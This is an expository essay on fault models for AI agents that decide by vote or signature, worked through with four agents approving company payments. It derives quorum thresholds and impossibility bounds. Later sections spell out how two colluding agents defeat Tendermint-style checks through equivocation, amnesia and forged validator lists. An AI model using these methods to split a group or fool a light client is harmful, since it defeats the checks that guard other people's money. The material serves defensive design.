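# Fault models for AI agents that decide by voting or signing, and whether lists of misbehaviour can be complete

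## How agents decide by vote or signature, and what counts as a fault

Consensus is the problem of getting several programs to agree on one decision when some of them may fail or misbehave. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) gave it its best-known form, in which generals camped around an enemy city can communicate only by messenger, and the loyal ones must adopt the same plan even though some generals are traitors. The paper was concerned with redundant computer hardware, but the same problem now arises when a group of AI agents, programs that usually run on a language model, must give a joint answer or authorise a joint action. An agent commits a fault when it departs from the behaviour its specification requires. A fault model specifies which faults the group must withstand, from how many members, and under what assumptions about the network and the signing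 keys.

Suppose four agents, A, B, C and D, manage a company's outgoing payments, and the bank releases a payment once three of them have signed an approval. The designers assume that at most one agent is Byzantine, meaning that it may do anything, including lie, fall silent or tell different agents different things. If n is the number of agents, f the assumed maximum number of Byzantine agents and q the number of votes a decision needs, then n = 4, f = 1 and q = 3. With these values of n and f, three is the only threshold that works, which follows from a short counting argument.

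### Choosing, approving and converging

Groups of agents settle things in at least three ways, and the ways fail differently.

In a plurality vote, each agent answers an open question, such as which budget an invoice belongs to, and the most frequent answer wins, with no minimum number of votes. If there is no central teller and each agent counts the votes it receives, a single liar can produce two winners. For example, if A votes for budget 1, B for budget 2 and C for budget 3, D can send A a vote for budget 1 and B a vote for budget 2. A then counts two votes for budget 1 and B counts two for budget 2, so each sees a clear but different winner. Lamport and colleagues concluded that all loyal generals, meaning the agents that are not faulty, must obtain the same votes before they apply a common voting rule.

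In approval by quorum, agents endorse or reject one fixed proposal, or abstain, and the action goes ahead when q of them endorse it. A quorum is any set of agents large enough to settle the matter. The payment scheme works this way, as does the opening example in *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026), where an operator asks several AI validators to widen a service account's rights from read-only inspection to write access over a live system. A fixed threshold guards against approval with too little support, but the agents don't compare the proposal with alternatives. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo, 2025) illustrates this drawback with seven agents whose answers differ in quality. Agent 4 happens to lead the round, and its mediocre answer becomes final because a majority, agents 4 to 7, votes for it, although better answers were available. Jo's own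 system, DecentLLMs, in effect returns to choosing among answers instead of approving one. Evaluator agents score every answer, and the system combines the scores in a way that resists a dishonest minority, then picks the best answer.

Agents can also converge on a value over several rounds. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each honest agent a starting number between 0 and 50. In every round the agents broadcast a proposed number with a justification, read the others' messages and voted on whether to stop. The run ended when two thirds of all agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. The agents in such a group must settle both the number and whether it is final, and the second is easy to get wrong. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) notes that agents which keep refining their answers may agree in one round and disagree in the next. Four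 agents negotiating a disputed invoice might all propose 400 euros in round six and three different figures in round seven, so a bank that paid after round six would have acted before they had settled on an amount.

### What a signature proves

The bank was not present when the agents deliberated, so it needs digitally signed votes, which an outsider can check. Each agent has a secret private key and a matching public key that anyone may know. To sign a text, the agent's software computes a short fingerprint of it, called a digest, and feeds the digest and the private key into the signing algorithm. Anyone who has the text, the signature and the public key can then check the signature.

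The *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists three uses for a digital signature: detecting unauthorised changes to the text, authenticating the signatory, and giving the recipient evidence to show a third party, so that the signatory cannot easily disown the text later. All three depend on the private key having stayed private. A valid signature shows that a particular key signed a particular text, but if anyone else has a copy of that key, it doesn't show that the key's owner signed.

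The distance from a signature to a sound judgment is greater still. The check involves a text, a key and some arithmetic, and none of these bears on whether C opened the invoice, understood it or judged it rightly. A script that signs whatever reaches its inbox produces signatures exactly as valid as those of a careful auditor. (Agents that keep every voting rule and still approve the wrong action are the subject of He and Yu's paper.)

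The signed text also has to identify the payment, because if C signs only the word "approved", anyone can attach that signature to any payment. In He and Yu's scheme, a signed judgment therefore includes, among other things, the signer's identity, the round, a digest of the proposed action, an identifier of the evidence the validators received and the verdict. A certificate is a set of at least q judgments that endorse the action, come from distinct validators and match in round, action, context, evidence and reported type of outcome. Three signatures over "round 12: pay 500 euros to supplier X for invoice 88" form a certificate, but two over that text and one over a payment of 5,000 euros do not. *HotStuff* (Yin, Malkhi and colleagues, 2018), a protocol for keeping copies of a service in step, forms a certificate from n − f votes, which for four agents is again three, and uses a cryptographic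 technique to merge the votes into one signature that can be verified with one public key.

### Agreement, validity, safety and liveness

Agreement means that no two correct agents decide differently on the same question, where a correct agent is one that follows its specification. Agreement would fail on invoice 88 if A received a certificate for paying supplier X, B received a certificate for paying supplier Y, and each passed its own to the bank as the group's decision. In *Declarative distributed algorithms as axiomatic theories in three-valued modal logic over semitopologies*, Gabbay (2025) defines the property to mean that honest participants observe the same value if they observe any value at all. A group that never decides anything therefore satisfies agreement.

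A group that approves every request does too. Validity excludes that by requiring the decision to meet a stated condition, which varies considerably between papers. Berdoz and colleagues require the final number to be one that some honest agent held at the start. The paper by He and Yu separates two conditions. The first is that the certificate is in order, meaning that enough distinct signers endorsed the same action in the same round, which any program can verify. The second is that the action is admissible, which may take too much computation or be too vaguely defined for the protocol to check. If all four agents sign a payment for goods that never arrived, the certificate is in order and agreement holds, but the company has lost its money.

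This gap has existed since the field began. Lamport and colleagues wanted their algorithm to guarantee that a few traitors could not lead the loyal generals to adopt a bad plan, but they did not formalise this requirement because they would have had to define a bad plan precisely. They replaced it with a narrower condition, that if the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order he sends.

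Such requirements fall into two types, safety and liveness. Safety means that nothing forbidden happens. It covers agreement and validity as well as simpler rules, and a bank that paid out on two signatures would violate it. Liveness means that the group eventually reaches a decision. If D has crashed and a badly written C waits to hear from D before voting, a legitimate payment stays at two signatures forever, and liveness has failed even though nobody has made a wrongful payment.

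The two types differ in how an observer detects them. A double payment leaves two certificates as evidence, but an observer can never be sure that a payment has stalled for good, because the third signature might still arrive. Experiments therefore need a deadline to count liveness failures. In the simulations of Berdoz and colleagues, a run that reaches round 50 counts as "no consensus", a failure of liveness. Their category of "invalid consensus" combines runs that stopped while the honest agents held different numbers, which violates agreement, with runs in which they all held a number that no honest agent had started with, which violates only validity.

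### Why two quorums must overlap

Two conflicting certificates for invoice 88 need two sets of signers, Q₁ and Q₂, each with at least q members. Adding up the two sets counts the agents in both of them twice, and the two sets together cannot contain more than the n agents that exist. Hence

|Q₁ ∩ Q₂| = |Q₁| + |Q₂| − |Q₁ ∪ Q₂| ≥ 2q − n.

If no signature has been forged, every agent in the overlap has signed both texts. At most f agents are Byzantine, so if 2q − n is greater than f, at least one agent in the overlap is correct. A correct agent signs at most one text per round, so the two certificates cannot both exist, whatever the Byzantine agents do.

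For the payment scheme, 2q − n is 6 − 4 = 2, which exceeds f = 1. Suppose that D is the traitor and that A, B and D have signed for supplier X. A second certificate, for supplier Y, also needs three signers. D will sign again, but C is the only agent who has not yet signed, so A or B would have to sign twice. *Odontoceti* (2025) proves the same result by contradiction for a network of 3f + 1 members and quorums of 2f + 1. Each certificate has at least f + 1 honest signers, so if no honest member signed both, there would be at least 2f + 2 honest members. Adding the f dishonest members gives at least 3f + 2, which is more than the network has. With f = 1, that would mean at least five agents in a network of four.

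Other thresholds fare worse.

| Votes needed (q) | Smallest overlap (2q − n) | Can two conflicting certificates form? | Can one silent agent block every decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | Yes, even if all four agents are correct | No |
| 3 | 2 | No | No |
| 4 | 4 | No | Yes |

At q = 2, the group can pay twice even if every agent is honest. A and B can approve one supplier while C and D, who haven't yet heard about it, approve the other, with each agent signing only once. At q = 4, a single crashed agent stops all payments. In general, with n agents of which up to f are faulty, safety requires 2q > n + f and liveness requires q ≤ n − f. Both can hold only if n > 3f.

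The threshold has to rise with the size of the group, and five agents need four signatures. If a company adds a fifth agent, E, for extra assurance but leaves q at three, it weakens its scheme, because 2q − n falls to 1. A, B and E can then certify one payment and C, D and E another, and only E has to sign both.

The argument covers only one round of one decision. When a group gives up on a round and starts another, correct agents may have to sign again, so the protocol needs further rules for what they may then support. The argument also doesn't establish validity, because the arithmetic is the same for a forged invoice as for a real one.

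### What a fault model has to state

A guarantee such as "no double payment" holds only under certain assumptions. Before proving agreement for a small voting protocol, Gabbay asks whether messages always arrive, whether participants can crash and whether any of them can be dishonest, and remarks that no choice is right or wrong so long as the assumptions are clear. These assumptions differ widely among the works cited so far.

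| Source | What faulty agents may do | How many | Network | Keys and identities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamport and colleagues, signed messages | Anything | Up to a stated number m | Every message arrives, and a missing one is noticeable | Nobody can forge a loyal general's signature; traitors may sign for one another |
| Yin and colleagues | Anything, under one coordinating adversary | Up to f of 3f + 1 | Timely only after some unknown moment | The adversary holds the faulty members' keys |
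| Jo | Anything, including collusion and conflicting messages | A minority of workers and a minority of evaluators | Known maximum delay | One key pair per agent |
| Berdoz and colleagues | Propose any value with any justification, but send everyone the same message | Up to one third | Synchronous rounds | No forged identities |
| He and Yu | Anything; the remaining agents keep the rules but may misjudge | Up to f, the same ones throughout | Timely only after some unknown moment | Authenticated messages; Byzantine agents may hold valid credentials |

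How much a test result is worth depends on what the faulty agents were allowed to do. In the budget vote, D gave A one answer and B another. Berdoz and colleagues exclude this behaviour from their simulations for simplicity, while Jo allows for it. A group that withstands the restricted kind of traitor may still fail against one that can give different agents different answers. A fault model should also cover how correct agents behave. Jo lets honest agents hallucinate as long as their answers stay within what a known probability distribution would predict, which is a substantial assumption about language models.

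The number f is likewise assumed, not measured, and a proof for f faulty agents does not cover f + 1. A model must also specify whether the faulty agents stay the same throughout. *High Performance Consensus without Duplication* (2022) distinguishes a static adversary, who must pick its victims at the beginning of a run, from an adaptive one, who can pick them during operation, for instance after seeing which agent leads the round. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) objects that the standard model treats the number of Byzantine agents as fixed and known, while in deployed groups it can grow as one agent infects another with malicious text, and concludes that the classical guarantees do not apply. That conclusion is too strong, because f is an upper limit and the guarantees fail only if the infection exceeds it. However, f must count every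 agent that misbehaves at any time during a decision. Suppose an attacker controls C in the morning and, after the operators have cleaned C up, D in the afternoon. Only one agent is faulty at a time, yet C and D may each have signed two payments. If A then signs only one of these payments and B only the other, both certificates are complete.

Whether a missing vote proves a fault depends on network timing. In a synchronous network, where every message arrives within a known delay, a member whose vote misses the deadline must be faulty. If delays have no limit, the other members can't tell whether D is slow or has crashed. Yin and colleagues adopt a widely used compromise called partial synchrony, in which messages between correct members arrive within a known bound, but only after an unknown moment when the network stabilises. Their protocol keeps its safety property throughout but guarantees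 progress only after that moment. For the company, a network outage would then delay payments without duplicating any.

The last entry is who controls the keys. Lamport and colleagues let traitors sign for one another, which does no harm because all of them already count towards the maximum. Sharing a secret between separate agents does cause harm. If one cloud password unlocks the keys of both C and D, a single break-in yields two signatures, so the assumption f = 1 was false from the start. Some protocols don't use signatures. *Simple-IT* (2026) relies on authenticated channels, which let the receiver of a message be sure who sent it but not prove it to anyone else. Agents that used only such channels would therefore have no certificate to show the bank.

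A designer can assume that a faulty agent may do anything, or can list particular misdeeds and a defence against each. The open question is whether any fixed list can cover every way a group's agreement might be violated. An answer has to state which property the list protects and which assumptions about agents, network and keys the list depends on.

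## Fault classes from crashes to arbitrary behaviour

The more freedom a fault model gives to the faulty agents, the more correct agents the group needs. Researchers therefore classify faults by what they let an agent do. In *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*, Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer (1988) rank four kinds of fault as "increasingly destructive", from stopping to arbitrary behaviour. They treat lateness separately, as a property of the network. Other classifications treat lateness as a fault of the agent, which gives the usual hierarchy of crash, omission, timing and Byzantine faults.

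### Four classes, each contained in the next

An agent with a crash fault follows its specification until it stops, and it never restarts. For example, D's quota of calls to its model provider may run out while D is sending its vote on invoice 88. If D contacts the others one at a time, A may receive the vote while B and C do not, so even a crash can leave correct agents with different information. If the quota renews at midnight and D resumes work, the fault was an omission rather than a crash in this strict sense.

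An agent with an omission fault also follows its specification, except that some of its messages never go out, or some messages that reach it have no effect. For example, D's model might format its vote incorrectly, and D's own software might then drop it. Or B's message might fall outside the text that C's model can process at once, so C carries on as if B had sent nothing.

A timing fault is a correct message outside the permitted interval. The message is usually late, as when D's model takes 90 seconds to process an invoice but the round closes after 60. A vote sent before the round opens is also a timing fault.

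A Byzantine agent may do anything, including telling A yes and B no. This can happen without malice. If D's software queries the model separately for each recipient, random variation in the model's output can produce two different votes. Recipients can also read the same message differently. Lamport and colleagues point out that connecting all processors to the same wire doesn't solve the problem, because a faulty device can emit a marginal signal that some processors read as 0 and others as 1. Language models can likewise interpret an ambiguous sentence differently. If D writes to everyone that the payment is fine once the delivery note is in, A may count that as a yes and B as a no.

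Each class contains the one before it. A crash is an omission of every message after a certain moment, an omission is a delay that never ends, and a Byzantine agent is free to be late. Hence

crash ⊂ omission ⊂ timing ⊂ Byzantine.

Because the classes are nested, a protocol that withstands one class also withstands every class it contains, and a proof that no protocol can withstand a class also applies to every class that contains it. Dwork and colleagues add an intermediate class, the authenticated Byzantine fault, in which an agent may do anything except forge another agent's signature.

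In a scheme that waits for a fixed number of votes, a missing vote delays the decision but does not make it wrong. He and Yu therefore list crash and omission faults as threats to liveness, not to agreement. Agreement is at risk once an agent can give different answers to different agents, and most of the theory concerns how many agents are needed to preserve agreement despite such faults.

### Why three agents cannot contain one liar

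Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980), in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, came to the problem through SIFT, a fault-tolerant computer for aircraft control. Its designers at first expected simple majority votes to be enough. The paper also showed that three processors cannot tolerate a fault in one of them, contrary to a common belief at the time.

One kind of agreement procedure must give every correct agent the same list of all agents' values, and the list must show the value each correct agent really holds. The entry for a faulty agent can be anything, as long as all correct agents record the same thing.

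When one of four agents lies, two rounds of messages are enough for the other three to agree. In the first round, every agent sends its value to the others. In the second, it reports what each of the others told it. Each agent then has three reports of each other agent's value, one from that agent and two from the remaining agents. It records the value that at least two of the reports give, or a blank if all three differ.

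This repairs the budget vote from the previous section, in which A voted for budget 1, B for 2 and C for 3, while D told A "1" and B "2". Suppose D also told C "2". A now has one report of "1", from D itself, and two of "2", from B and C, so it records 2 as D's vote. B and C also record 2. All three hold the list 1, 2, 3, 2 and choose budget 2. If D had told each of them something different, all three would have recorded a blank. D can also lie in the second round, for instance by telling A that B voted for budget 3, but A has B's own message and C's report, which both give 2, so it still records 2 for B. D can still influence the result, but all correct agents reach the same one.

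With three agents, the second round no longer helps. Suppose A must pass on an instruction, "pay" or "reject", to B and C, and one of the three may be a traitor. Lamport and colleagues require correct receivers to do the same thing, and to do what A says if A is correct.

Suppose A is correct and tells B and C "pay", but C is a traitor and tells B that A said "reject". B must pay, because A is correct. Now suppose A is the traitor instead, and tells B "pay" and C "reject". C truthfully reports to B that A said "reject". B has received the same two messages in both cases, so it must pay again. By the same reasoning with B and C exchanged, C must reject whenever A tells it to, whatever B reports. So when A is the traitor, B pays and C rejects, and the group is split.

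More rounds don't help either. Lamport and colleagues warn that such informal reasoning is notoriously unreliable for these algorithms, and refer to the proof by Pease and colleagues, which allows unlimited rounds of messages and also covers larger groups. The proof divides up to 3f agents into three camps of at most f members and constructs three possible histories. The first camp cannot distinguish one pair of these histories and the second camp cannot distinguish another, so the two camps record different values for the third.

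Lamport and colleagues prove the general bound by a reduction to three agents. If six agents could tolerate two traitors, three agents could tolerate one by each simulating two of the six, because the one traitor would control only two simulated agents. Without signatures, three agents cannot tolerate one traitor, so n agents can tolerate f traitors only if n exceeds 3f.

Lamport and colleagues show that the bound also holds for approximate agreement, as when agents negotiating an amount may finish a few euros apart. In their version, loyal generals need only attack within ten minutes of each other and of the time the commander ordered. If three generals could do this, the commander could encode "attack" as one o'clock and "retreat" as two o'clock. A lieutenant who settled on a time close to either hour would follow the matching order, and one whose time fell in between would ask the other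 lieutenant. The three would then reach exact agreement, which the bound rules out.

When n exceeds 3f, reaching agreement still takes many messages. The general procedure takes f + 1 rounds, because agents must report what others reported about what others said. In the version by Lamport and colleagues, sending a single value takes 3 + 6 = 9 messages among four agents with one possible traitor, and 6 + 30 + 120 = 156 among seven agents with two. Calling a language model for each of those 156 messages would be expensive, but ordinary software can do the relaying.

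### What signatures change when delays have a known limit

B could not tell whether A or C was lying. If A has to sign its instruction, C can no longer alter it or invent a "reject" that A never sent, though C can still withhold it.

Lamport and colleagues built an algorithm on this idea. The sender signs its instruction and sends it to every other agent. An agent that receives an instruction it has not seen before adds it to its set of instructions, countersigns it and forwards it to the agents that have not yet signed it. When no more messages can arrive, each agent applies the same rule to its set. For example, the rule might be to follow the instruction if the set contains exactly one and otherwise reject the payment.

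If A is the traitor among three agents A, B and C, it can send B a signed "pay" and C a signed "reject". B and C forward their copies to each other, so both end up with the set {pay, reject} and both reject. They also know that A is the traitor, since only A could have signed both messages.

The agents need more rounds if there are more traitors. Suppose A and D are both traitors in the group of four. A sends a signed "pay" to B and C, and a signed "reject" to D. If D shows the "reject" only to B in round two, and the procedure ends there, B holds two instructions and C holds one. A third round lets B pass the "reject" on to C. D might instead wait until round three to show B the "reject", when it is too late for B to forward it. To prevent this, the agents accept an instruction in round three only if it carries three signatures, A's and two others. D can add its own signature, but neither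 B nor C has signed a "reject", so the instruction has only two signatures.

The same argument works for any f, with f + 1 rounds. An instruction that arrives in the last round carries the signatures of f agents besides the sender. If the sender is a traitor, at most f − 1 of those agents can be traitors, so at least one is correct and has already forwarded the instruction to everybody. All correct agents therefore finish with the same set. Pease and colleagues had proved a matching result two years earlier, using what they called authenticators.

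Signatures ensure that correct agents share the same list of votes, but they don't ensure that the list reflects those agents' own opinions. With two traitors among four agents, half the votes on the list may be false, and the correct agents cannot identify which half by any counting rule. For honest votes to outnumber false ones, n must be at least 2f + 1. This is probably why a later note on the paper by Pease and colleagues gives 2f + 1 as the number that suffices with signatures, although the paper itself sets no such minimum.

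The algorithm also depends on deadlines, which work only if the network delivers every message within a known time. Otherwise an agent cannot know when no more messages can arrive. In the three-agent case, suppose the network delays the messages between B and C past the deadline. B then has only "pay" and C has only "reject". Each acts on what it has, so a single traitor splits the group despite the signatures.

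### Why the bound returns under partial synchrony

Dwork and colleagues reject the solution of setting a generous deadline and counting any agent that misses it as faulty. If the deadline turns out to be too short, all the agents may soon count as faulty, and a consensus guarantee does not cover what faulty agents decide. For example, four agents that depend on one model provider could all miss a 60-second deadline in the same busy hour, which would exceed f = 1 although none of them had malfunctioned.

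They therefore attribute lateness to the network and assume partial synchrony, which they consider in two forms. In the form described in the previous section, a known limit on delays takes effect at some unknown moment. In the other, a limit holds throughout, but nobody knows it in advance. The next table gives the smallest group for which a protocol can withstand f faulty agents, where f is at least 1. The figures come from their paper and assume that the agents' clocks run in step.

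| Fault class | Known maximum delay | Partial synchrony | No limit on delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | Any size | 2f + 1 | Impossible |
| Omission | Any size | 2f + 1 | Impossible |
| Byzantine, with signatures | Any size | 3f + 1 | Impossible |
| Byzantine, without signatures | 3f + 1 | 3f + 1 | Impossible |

The last column reflects earlier work showing that, without any limit on delay, no deterministic protocol can guarantee a decision if even one agent may crash. Surprisingly, signed messages still require 3f + 1 agents under partial synchrony, where signatures no longer reduce the number needed.

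The proof compares three histories, which can be illustrated with three agents, A, B and C. In the first history, C has crashed, and A and B both favour paying. They have to decide without C, since they cannot wait forever for an agent that may have crashed. They must decide to pay, because C might only be slow and might also favour paying, in which case any other decision would go against a unanimous group. In the second history, A has crashed, B and C favour rejecting, and they reject for the same reasons.

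In the third history no agent has crashed, but B is a traitor. A favours paying and C favours rejecting. B behaves towards A exactly as it did in the first history and towards C exactly as it did in the second. The network delays all messages between A and C until both have decided. A pays because it cannot distinguish this history from the first, and C rejects because it cannot distinguish it from the second.

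B signed contradictory messages with its own key, without forging anything. A and C each hold half of the proof, but they put the halves together only after the decision. With a known maximum delay, A could have waited for C's messages before acting. Under partial synchrony A can't wait, because C may never answer. In larger groups, the same argument applies to three camps of up to f members each, so it rules out every n up to 3f, which matches the quorum arithmetic of the previous section.

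Signatures still reduce the maximum number of rounds here. In a simplified model that proceeds in rounds, Dwork and colleagues give a signed protocol for n agents that finishes within 4(n + 1) rounds after the network stabilises. Their unsigned protocol takes up to 6(n + 1) because it uses extra rounds of agents echoing each other's messages in place of signatures. For four agents, the limits are 20 rounds with signatures and 30 without.

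### What a narrower class saves, and what it risks

As the table shows, under partial synchrony a company that expects nothing worse than a crash needs three agents and two signatures per payment, while a company that allows for one Byzantine agent needs four agents and three signatures. The three-agent scheme works as long as agents fail only by stopping. If C signs a payment to supplier X together with A, and one to supplier Y together with B, the bank receives two complete certificates. This can happen even when the protocol works as designed, because the design assumes that no agent will behave as C did.

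Hybrid models are a compromise that counts different kinds of fault separately. Older ones, designed for closed networks such as data centres, tolerate many agents that fall silent and fewer that send wrong messages, on the assumption that machines behind a firewall are more likely to crash than to turn malicious. *Basilic* (Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli, 2022) addresses the opposite case, which arises in blockchains, ledgers that many parties maintain jointly. Participants in a blockchain can steal money by causing a disagreement, but their owners keep them online to earn rewards. The model therefore divides faulty agents into three kinds: Byzantine, deceitful and benign.

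The definitions depend on the idea of conflicting messages. Two messages conflict if a correct agent could have sent either one but would never send both, and sending them to different correct agents helps cause disagreement. If D sends "yes" to A and "no" to B in the same round of the same decision, the two messages normally conflict. If D sends both agents the same "yes" with different explanations, the explanations may contradict each other, but they don't endanger agreement in a protocol that counts only the votes.

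A deceitful agent sends conflicting messages to split the correct agents. It may behave correctly between attempts and may keep trying even when it cannot succeed, but it does not deviate in any other way, such as by crashing. A benign agent is faulty but never sends conflicting messages. It may crash, send outdated messages or send invalid ones that the others discard, so the class is wider than omission faults. A Byzantine agent can combine all of these behaviours, for example by sending conflicting messages and then going silent, which neither narrower class allows.

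Let t, d and b be the numbers of Byzantine, deceitful and benign agents. (Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli write q for the benign ones, but here q remains the number of votes a decision needs.) Under partial synchrony, agreement requires q > (n + t + d)/2, because Byzantine and deceitful agents can vote twice. Reaching a decision requires q ≤ n − t − b, because Byzantine and benign agents may not vote at all. A whole number q can satisfy both conditions only if

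n > 3t + d + 2b.

The three histories from the previous proof explain the coefficients. Two of the three camps each crash in one of the histories. Benign agents can crash, so they can fill either of these camps and count twice. The middle camp only has to contradict itself, so deceitful agents can fill it and count once. Byzantine agents can fill any of the three camps, so they count three times.

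For a group of ten agents, the formula gives the following.

| Faulty agents | 3t + d + 2b | Agreement needs | A decision needs | Votes to require |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Byzantine | 9 | q > 6.5 | q ≤ 7 | 7 |
| 5 deceitful, 2 benign | 9 | q > 7.5 | q ≤ 8 | 8 |
| 1 Byzantine, 4 deceitful, 2 benign | 11 | q > 7.5 | q ≤ 7 | None works |

In the second row, seven of the ten agents are faulty, and the three correct ones still reach the same decision. A decision needs eight votes, so even if both benign agents vote, at least three votes must come from deceitful agents, which are trying to cause a split. The protocol by Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli deals with this by expelling deceitful agents. Agents sign their messages, and when a phase times out, they share all the messages they have received. Two conflicting messages from one sender prove that it cheated, so the others remove it from the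 group and lower the threshold by one. If all five deceitful agents are removed, five agents remain and the threshold falls to three, which the correct agents can meet on their own. Deceitful agents that never contradict themselves supply the votes that the decision needs.

With ten agents, the threshold has to suit the expected mix of faults. If the designers require seven votes and then face five deceitful agents, those five can complete one certificate with two of the other agents and a second, conflicting certificate with two different ones. If they require eight votes and then face three Byzantine agents that stay silent, only seven voters remain and no payment goes through. A threshold that is too high is the safer mistake for a company that cannot recall its payments.

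Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli also give a higher fault tolerance for a weaker goal called eventual consensus, in which correct agents may disagree for a time but must agree in the end. The condition n > 2t + d + b suffices, so a group of ten agents could tolerate four Byzantine members. This guarantee may be enough for a ledger whose entries can be corrected, but not for a payment that cannot be reversed once it has left the bank.

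The third row of the table shows that misclassifying one agent can put a system outside the model. Suppose one of the five supposedly deceitful agents exhausts its quota before voting. Together with the two benign agents, three are now silent, and the remaining seven cannot supply eight votes. An agent that might either contradict itself or go silent should be classed as Byzantine, and reclassifying this one raises the total from 9 to 11, which is more than ten agents can tolerate.

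Mixed behaviour is hard to avoid with language-model agents. D, whose model gives A and B different answers, can also run out of quota or miss a deadline. It then no longer counts as deceitful, because a deceitful agent by definition has only the first of these defects. A designer who cannot exclude mixed behaviour has to count all seven faulty agents as Byzantine, and would then need 22 agents instead of ten. An agent that follows every voting rule but misjudges the invoice fits none of the narrower classes, nor the Byzantine class as these protocols count it.

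## How signed votes can still produce two conflicting decisions

If two of the four payment agents are faulty, the bank can receive two complete certificates for invoice 88, one for supplier X and one for supplier Y. The faulty agents, C and D, might sign for both suppliers in the same round, or sign for X in one round and for Y in a later one. Either way, two faulty agents exceed the assumed maximum of one, so the counting argument no longer applies. The signed votes remain as evidence, though, and a designer who knows what misbehaviour is needed to produce conflicting certificates can look for it in the record.

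Researchers have worked out this list of misdeeds for Tendermint, a widely used voting protocol, and have checked it by machine. *The latest gossip on BFT consensus* (Buchman, Kwon and Milosevic, 2018) describes the protocol, and later analyses build on that description. *SoK* (Taheri-Boshrooyeh and Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi, 2026), a survey of research on Tendermint, reports that Tendermint has secured the Cosmos Hub, a large blockchain, since 2019.

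### Two votes and a lock

Tendermint settles one question at a time, in one or more rounds. In each round, one agent, the proposer, suggests a value, and all agents then vote twice. The agents take turns as proposer in a fixed order. An agent uses the first vote, the prevote, to signal that it could support the value, and the second, the precommit, to signal that it is ready to make the value final.

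An agent prevotes for a proposed payment if the payment is valid and the agent's earlier commitments allow it. Otherwise, or if no proposal arrives in time, it prevotes "nil", which supports no payment. An agent that sees three prevotes for the payment before its deadline locks on the payment and precommits it. Otherwise, it precommits nil. Three precommits for the same payment in the same round count as a decision and form the certificate that goes to the bank. If they don't arrive in time, the agents start another round.

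An agent locked on X prevotes only for X or nil in later rounds, with one exception. It may prevote for Y if it has seen three prevotes for Y from an earlier round that is at least as recent as the one in which it locked on X.

Without this exception, the group could get stuck even if nobody lied. Suppose that A, B and C prevote for X in round 0, but the network is slow, so only A sees all three prevotes and locks on X. In round 1, B, C and D prevote for Y, but only B sees all three and locks on Y. Then D crashes, so every later decision needs A, B and C to vote for the same value. That would never happen if A and B kept their locks forever. The three prevotes from round 1 allow A to switch to Y.

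Switching is safe as long as at most one agent is faulty. If three agents have precommitted X, at least two of them are correct and locked on X. A locked agent switches to Y only after three agents have prevoted Y, and the other two agents cannot supply three prevotes on their own. Buchman and colleagues prove by induction over the rounds that the locked agents therefore never switch.

### Equivocation: two signatures in one round

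Now suppose C and D are both faulty, and it is C's turn to propose. C sends A a proposal to pay X and sends B a proposal to pay Y. A prevotes for X and B for Y. C and D sign prevotes for both payments, but send A only those for X and B only those for Y. A then holds three prevotes for X, from A, C and D, so it locks on X and precommits it. B does the same with Y. C and D precommit both payments, again sending each correct agent only the precommit that matches its own.

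A ends up with a certificate for X signed by A, C and D, and B ends up with a certificate for Y signed by B, C and D. Both correct agents followed every rule but decided differently. C and D signed conflicting votes in the same round, which is called equivocation.

In Tendermint, agents pass on the votes they receive, so A will eventually see the votes for Y. The attack still works because A has already decided on X by then. Cosmos' *Fork accountability*, part of the documentation of a network of Tendermint blockchains, describes the same attack for groups of any size. There, the attack requires only that the matching votes reach each correct agent long before the conflicting ones.

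### Amnesia: a lock that two agents ignore

C and D can also split the group without signing twice in one round. In round 0, A proposes X. The proposal does not reach B in time, so B prevotes nil. A, C and D prevote for X and then precommit it. A collects the three precommits and decides on X. The network delays these messages to B, which precommits nil and doesn't learn of A's decision.

In round 1 it is C's turn to propose, and it proposes Y. B holds no lock, so it prevotes for Y. C and D should prevote nil, because they are locked on X and nobody has seen three prevotes for Y, but they prevote for Y too. B now has three prevotes for Y, including its own, so it locks on Y and precommits it. C and D also precommit Y, so B decides on Y.

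| Agent | Prevote, round 0 | Precommit, round 0 | Prevote, round 1 | Precommit, round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | X | X | None, already decided | None |
| B | Nil | Nil | Y | Y |
| C | X | X | Y | Y |
| D | X | X | Y | Y |

No agent has signed two conflicting votes in one round. The fault occurs between the second and third columns, when C and D back a new payment without the evidence that would release them from the old one. This is called amnesia, because the faulty agents act as if they had forgotten their locks. The safety argument requires two correct agents to be locked on X, but here only A is.

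C and D can even sign the earlier votes afterwards. Cosmos calls this attack "back to the past", and a version of it works with four agents. In round 0, C and D prevote for X, so A locks on X and precommits it. D then precommits nil, C sends no precommit, and B, which has seen none of these votes, precommits nil, so X is not decided. In round 1, B, C and D certify Y, and A accepts the decision when it sees their precommits. Later, C and D sign precommits for X that refer to round 0. Together with the precommit A made in that round, these form a certificate for X.

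The correct agents still agree on Y, so this attack harms only an outsider such as the bank, which might see the certificate for X first and pay the wrong supplier. The existing classes of fault also cover this attack. D equivocated by precommitting both nil and X in round 0. C precommitted X in round 0 and prevoted Y in round 1, which are the same votes an agent with amnesia would leave.

### Votes for an invalid record

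Tendermint's documentation calls the third class of attack "lunatic". A lunatic agent signs something that fails the application's validity test. The company's test might require that the invoice exists, that the account has enough money to pay it, and that the new balance follows from the previous one.

Taken alone, such votes are an attack on validity, and Cosmos classifies them that way. If C and D sign a payment for an invoice that doesn't exist, correct agents will not add their signatures, so the payment has only two. Even a third faulty signer would produce one wrong decision rather than two conflicting ones. Cosmos adds that the votes can also be used to forge a record that competes with the genuine one.

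Such a forgery works against light clients, programs that check signatures but do not recompute the record, such as the bank in the example. Suppose the agents' record includes a list of current members, and the bank, which last looked a month ago, accepts a new list if more than a third of the members it knows have signed it. This rule is meant to ensure that at least one of the signers is correct. C and D make up half of the old list, so the bank will accept a record they sign in which the members are C, D and two newcomers they control. The new group can then certify a payment to Y while the genuine record shows a payment to X.

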